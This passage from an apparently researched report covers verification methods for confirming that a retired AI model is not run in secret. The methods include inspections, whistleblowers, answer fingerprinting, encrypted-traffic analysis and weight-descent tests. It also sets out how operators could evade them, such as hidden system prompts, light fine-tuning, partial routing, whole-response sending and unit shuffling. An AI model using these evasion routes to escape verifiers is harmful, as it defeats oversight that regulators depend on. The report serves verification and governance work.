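Inspections are more useful at declared sites, where the operator might put two extra servers in a back room. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from nuclear inspection, in which inspectors check a building against its plans, including during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

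Purchase records can reveal a large project because data centres need many specialised parts besides chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That roughly limits the size of any hidden cluster, but a million chips could still run 62,500 copies of the example model, at sixteen chips per copy.

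Open sources such as news reports, building permits and social media posts also reveal construction more readily than use. They might expose a retired model if someone sold access to it publicly. Baker and colleagues warn that the effects of a secret deployment may become visible only after it has caused harm.

### Asking the people who know

Whistleblowing needs no new technology, and a single whistleblower can reveal an installation of any size. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of what their employer has declared, so they can recognise false statements. Verifiers would meet staff in person regularly, accept anonymous reports and possibly pay rewards. They could also interview staff who do not intend to reveal anything, and look for inconsistencies between their accounts. To protect trade secrets, both sides would agree beforehand on a narrow range of questions.

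These methods depend on the number of people who know. By Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be

1 − 0.99^287 ≈ 94%.

With five people, it falls to about 5%. The real figure is probably lower, because the operator would choose people it trusted. Scher and Thiergart also suggest tracking the experts who could train a leading model or design its chips, but running a finished model takes only ordinary engineering skills.

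Interviews are more promising if the verifier asks about the past. Only a few people may know that a retired model is still running, but many more handled it while it was in service, and one of them may remember an unlisted copy. The verifier should therefore interview storage engineers, researchers and cloud contractors separately when the model is retired, before they change jobs, and compare their answers with the operator's register of copies.

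National intelligence agencies might find an installation as small as two servers by intercepting a message or recruiting someone involved. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from such agencies, as Baker and colleagues note. But their success is hard to predict, so finding nothing is weak evidence that a small installation does not exist. Other countries may also be unable to check the agencies' evidence.

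An operator may not need a secret site, since it can rent sixteen accelerators from a cloud company. The model would then run in an openly operated data center, alongside a lot of legitimate work. Some of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, which would help unless the operator rented through a front company. Even an accurate rental record would not normally show which model the customer ran, only how many chips it used and for how long.

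## Recognising a retired model from its answers

Rental records cannot identify a model, but a verifier can test a service that is open to the public. Different models rarely respond alike to the same prompts, so a verifier with a record of the retired model's answers can send the service the same prompts and compare. Asking the suspected model for its name is useless because the operator can tell it what to reply.

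### Comparing two sets of answers

Models choose each token partly at random, so the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The verifier therefore has to compare many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this with a two-sample test, which estimates whether two sets of data came from the same source. For a retired model, it would work like this:

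1. Before the retirement, the verifier sends the model 25 prompts ten times each and saves the answers.
2. Later, it sends the same prompts to the suspected service with the same settings.
3. It takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. It averages these counts within each set and between the two sets.
4. It calculates distance = agreement within the recordings + agreement within the new answers − 2 × agreement between the sets. If one model produced both sets, this should be close to zero.
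5. It mixes all the answers, splits them at random many times and recalculates the distance. If the real distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, it concludes that the models differ.

With ten answers per prompt, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting that someone had compressed a model or added a hidden statistical mark to its text. It told different models apart every time, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, where it succeeded about 75% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per test, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

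Those researchers wanted to catch a service that was not running the model it advertised. A verifier of retirement wants to catch a service that is running a particular model, so the test's false negatives become false positives and vice versa. When the test fails to distinguish two Llama models, a customer misses a substitution, but a verifier wrongly accuses a service of running the retired one.

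### False alarms and misses

Suppose that a retired model, asked for a random number between 1 and 100, answered "42" 60% of the time, while a permitted model does so 40% of the time. The verifier has 100 recorded answers and collects 100 new ones. It declares a match if the shares of "42" differ by at most 14 percentage points. Chance alone makes the difference vary, with a standard deviation of

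√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points.

The verifier can reduce false alarms by requiring a match on several prompts, but it will then miss the retired model more often. The table assumes that each prompt separates the two models equally well.

| Prompts that must all match | Chance of missing the retired model | Chance of wrongly accusing the permitted model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 21% |
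| 2 | 7% | 5% |
| 3 | 11% | 1% |

In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) tested 165 models with a total of 40 prompts like this one in four languages, asking for things such as numbers, letters, colours, cities and coin flips. Bruckner measured the distance between two models on a scale from 0 (identical answer distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was typically 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between the answers of different models.

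With all 40 prompts, each kind of error occurred 7.3% of the time at the threshold where the two were equally common. With 16 prompts and 15 answers to each, the rate was 9.5%. This smaller test uses 240 one-word answers and costs a few cents at most.

Whether a 9.5% error rate is good enough depends on how the verifier chose the service. If an informant's tip makes it 50% likely that a service runs the retired model, a match raises this to about 90%. But if the verifier scans 200 services and only one runs the model, it should expect about 19 false matches, so any single match is about 5% likely to be right. Repeating the test would not remove all of these, because a close relative of the retired model would probably match again.

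Bruckner found one case that resembles a renamed model. The distance between Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, and an openly published Qwen model was only 0.141, about the same as between two samples from one model. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation.

Another method, LLMmap, sends a model eight specially written prompts and uses the answers to pick the closest match from a library of known models. It identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy, according to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026). In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested LLMmap on six services whose models they knew. It wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions. The two-sample test missed 19% of substitutions. In a check for a retired model, these misses would be false alarms,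 because the test would mistake a different model for the retired one.

Zhang and colleagues based the substitutions in this check on their earlier audit of 24 endpoints run by three unofficial resellers. In that audit, 11 endpoints did not match the advertised model. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model. LLMmap can identify only models in its library, so someone has to add the retired model before it is deleted.

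### What changes a model's answers

Compression may not hide a retired model very well. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the two-sample test detected compression of smaller models less than 20% of the time, so a compressed copy would usually still match the recordings. Gao and colleagues detected compression much more often, so the verifier should also record answers from compressed versions of the model.

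Further training is a bigger problem. Gao and colleagues could usually detect a change after a single pass of training on only 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test used encyclopedia text. A retired model with the same light training might therefore fail to match its own recordings. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more suitable test, which checks whether the suspect's answers agree with the original's more often than with those of unrelated control models. Heavy training can defeat this approach too. Bruckner found that an Nvidia model built from Llama 3.3 gave answers closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's.

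The same weights can also behave differently on different software. When two companies served the same model, the typical distance between their answers was 0.23, and in 10 of 34 comparisons it was large enough to suggest two different models. A test based on answers could therefore easily miss a retired model that has moved to a new host.

Operators can also add a system prompt, a hidden instruction that precedes the user's question. Bruckner used the same system prompt throughout and left testing reworded questions to later work, so it is unclear how well the method would recognise a model given an operator's hidden instructions.

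A match is good evidence that a suspected service runs the retired model. Bruckner argues that a dishonest reseller could pass the test only by matching the advertised model's answers to any everyday question, which would practically require running that model. A mismatch is weak evidence that the service doesn't run the retired model, because the operator only has to make the answers look different. A hidden instruction never to answer "42" might be enough for one prompt, and brief extra training might be enough for all of them.

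An operator could also send only some requests to the retired model. If it answered 10% of requests in the example above, the share of answers that were "42" would rise from 40% to 42%. Even a verifier who knew exactly how the permitted model answers would need about 4,700 answers for an 80% chance of noticing the change. The operator could also keep the retired model for chosen customers, where the verifier's account would never reach it.

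Along with text, some services report log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each possible token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) examines whether these values for a single token can reveal a change to the model, since fine-tuning or compression usually affects every weight. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, achieved similar performance from text alone by finding prompts for which two tokens are tied as the model's first choice. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie. If a suspected service showed the same ties as the retired model on many such prompts, that would probably be strong evidence that it runs that model's exact weights, though Chauvin and colleagues designed their method to detect changes, not to recognise old models.

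### Timing and size of encrypted packets

A network carrier, or a regulator with its help, may be able to see a service's traffic but not decrypt it. Many services send an answer piece by piece as the model generates it, so the timing and size of the packets carry information about the model.

*LLMs Have Rhythm* (Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) first measured the time between tokens for 16 small models on one graphics card. Larger models were generally slower. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters took about 3 milliseconds per token, and one with 9 billion took about 10. Over the internet between Qatar and Sweden, delays varied by 100 milliseconds or more, so simple averages no longer separated the models. The researchers then trained a neural network on 36 features of the traffic and tested it on ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

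In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models of about 3 to 15 billion parameters. They ran the models on their own server and captured the traffic close to it, which avoided most network noise. The first three scores below are F1 scores, which account for both wrong and missed identifications, and the rest are accuracies.

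| Study | Test condition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Alhazbi and colleagues | A different day | 85% |
| Alhazbi and colleagues | A different country's network | 74% |
| Alhazbi and colleagues | Through a virtual private network | 71% |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | Ten models | 97.7% |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | Twenty models | 92.2% |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | Reworded prompts | 69.5%, down from 93.2% |
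| Pouryousef and colleagues | A different randomness setting | 75.0–88.8%, down from 93.2% |

Network traffic can sometimes distinguish models that share an architecture, which might be difficult to do from electrical signals. Pouryousef and colleagues correctly identified one version of a 14-billion-parameter model 100% of the time and another version 96.7% of the time. But their method recognises the whole serving system, including its software. The most useful clue was the size of each burst of packets, and the smallest burst was a fixed size for each model. They suggest the fixed size may come from extra records that the server adds to the answer. If those records include the model's name, renaming the model would change the clue.

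In both studies, the task was to identify which of several known models produced the traffic. A detector built this way has to pick one of those models, even if a different one produced the traffic. As with electrical signals, it also needs example traffic from the retired model running on similar hardware. Alhazbi and colleagues found that small models ran roughly ten times slower on an ordinary processor than on a graphics card, and they recommend recalibrating after hardware changes, which nobody can do for a deleted model.

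Operators can disguise the traffic by padding packets with random data or by batching, which means sending several tokens together. With batching, an observer sees the timing of groups instead of single tokens (*NetEcho*, 2025). *Whisper Leak* (2025) tested both defences against an observer trying to detect a conversation's topic. On an especially vulnerable model, batching five tokens lowered the observer's score from 98.2% to 94.8%, and random padding lowered it from 97.5% to 92.9%. These defences may affect model identification differently.

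Sending the whole answer at once would hide much more. When Pouryousef and colleagues used only the total size of the response, accuracy fell to 23%, compared with 10% for guessing. An operator hiding a retired model could do this with almost no drawback except making users wait. Traffic analysis is therefore better for choosing which services to question than for proving what they run.

### Testing descent from the weights

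If an inspector finds a suspicious file of weights, the verifier can test whether its model descends from the retired one. Training starts from random numbers, and traces of them remain in the trained weights. As a result, the fifth unit in a layer of the retired model usually resembles the fifth unit in the same layer of a fine-tuned copy, but it would resemble the fifth unit in a separately trained model only by chance.

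*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a statistical test. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. If the models were trained independently, the pairing is effectively a random shuffle, so the researchers can calculate the exact probability of a match this good occurring by chance.

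Researchers took 21 models that shared the Llama 2 architecture and tested each of the 210 possible pairs to see whether the two models were related. The test found all 69 related pairs, including those with a model that its developers had trained on another 750 billion tokens. It also confirmed that a leaked Mistral model came from Llama 2.

Because the probabilities are exact, the verifier can choose the false-alarm rate. To keep the chance of any false alarm to at most 1% when comparing the retired model with 100,000 files, it should require a match that would occur by chance less than once in ten million comparisons.

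An operator can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the units, so Zhu and colleagues developed a second test that first aligns the two models by how their units respond to inputs. It gave values near zero, meaning a clear relationship, for every related pair they tried, even after they retrained whole layers from scratch. On 141 unrelated pairs, its output behaved like a probability, though it is not an exact one. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that some direct comparisons of weights become less reliable after extensive fine-tuning, while a method called TrFP still gave similarities close to 1.

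Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent, because its training starts from new random numbers. To detect distillation, researchers look for signs that the suspect model was trained on the original's answers. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) relies on models' tendency to predict text from their training data better than other text.

In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) made the comparison more precise by training two groups of small models, one on the original model's written reasoning and the other only on reference answers. They then measured how well a suspect model predicted the original's reasoning and checked which group it resembled. The test detected every model distilled from the original, with the false-alarm rate set at 2%. The study used one original and one type of suspect, so the result is encouraging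 but gives little indication of how the test would perform on large commercial models.

### What to record before deletion

For an archived model, the verifier can ask the operator to reopen the archive and produce new answers, which some tests need for comparison. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) describes one such test, which checks ordinary conversations against new reference answers from the claimed model. After four checked replies, it detected 89% to 95% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 2% to 7% of conversations without one.

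If the operator is going to delete the model, the verifier must first collect everything it might need later. A fuller record makes the model easier to recognise but may also help someone imitate it.

| Record | What it could help recognise | Would it help an imitator? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 one-word answers to 40 prompts | The same model behind a service | Hardly at all |
| Longer answers to a few hundred harmless prompts | The same model and close derivatives | Very little |
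| Packet timings on several types of server | The same model in encrypted traffic | No |
| The weights of one layer | Descendants whose weights the verifier can inspect | Very little |
| The order of some public training documents | Descendants | Very little |
| Written reasoning on many difficult problems | Distilled models | Yes, because it is good training material |

The first two records are cheap and safe enough to require for almost every retirement. Bruckner spent an average of 21 cents per model on one-word answers. A layer containing a billion weights would take up 2 gigabytes, or 0.2% of the example model, and could not run by itself. The verifier should choose the layer secretly, since an operator that knew which layer was chosen could retrain it. Keeping a dangerous model's full reasoning is a bad idea unless the prompts are unrelated to the danger.

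A record of the order of a model's training documents identifies the model without containing any of its weights or answers. Models tend to remember documents from late in training better than earlier ones, so a descendant's memory should partly follow the original order. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this to test whether one model descends from another. For legal or commercial reasons, developers may not want to disclose their training data, so the paper suggests using only a part they are willing to share, such as the order of Wikipedia articles.

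Developers can also plant a fingerprint by training a model to give particular answers to secret prompts. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* proposes linking the prompts and answers cryptographically so that nobody can falsely claim ownership later. Further training can remove these fingerprints. *KinGuard* (2026) found that fine-tuning erased Chain & Hash completely and made another scheme, IF, unreliable. However, IF survived at 100% in the fine-tuning tests in *DNF* (2026). A planted fingerprint may help a developer find a stolen copy, but it is much less useful for checking on the developer itself, which knows the secret prompts and can train the model to stop giving those answers.

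The verifier also needs to know that the recordings come from the right model. An operator planning to cheat could connect a different model during the recording session, and the retired model would then never match the recordings. The verifier can guard against this by buying access as an ordinary customer and making some recordings before anyone announces the retirement. It should record answers under several randomness settings and system prompts and from several hosts, and keep its prompts secret so that the operator cannot prepare answers to them. A retired model's weights no longer change, so its recordings don't need the regular updates that fingerprints of models in service do, and they stay useful as long as the verifier can reproduce the settings.

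None of these records helps if the verifier has nothing to compare them with. A group that runs the model privately on two servers has no public endpoint for the verifier to query, and it will not hand over its weights. It might publish text that the model wrote, and *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* includes a test of whether text came from a particular model. But the test can require a lot of text, and a group that only wants the model's advice has no reason to publish any.
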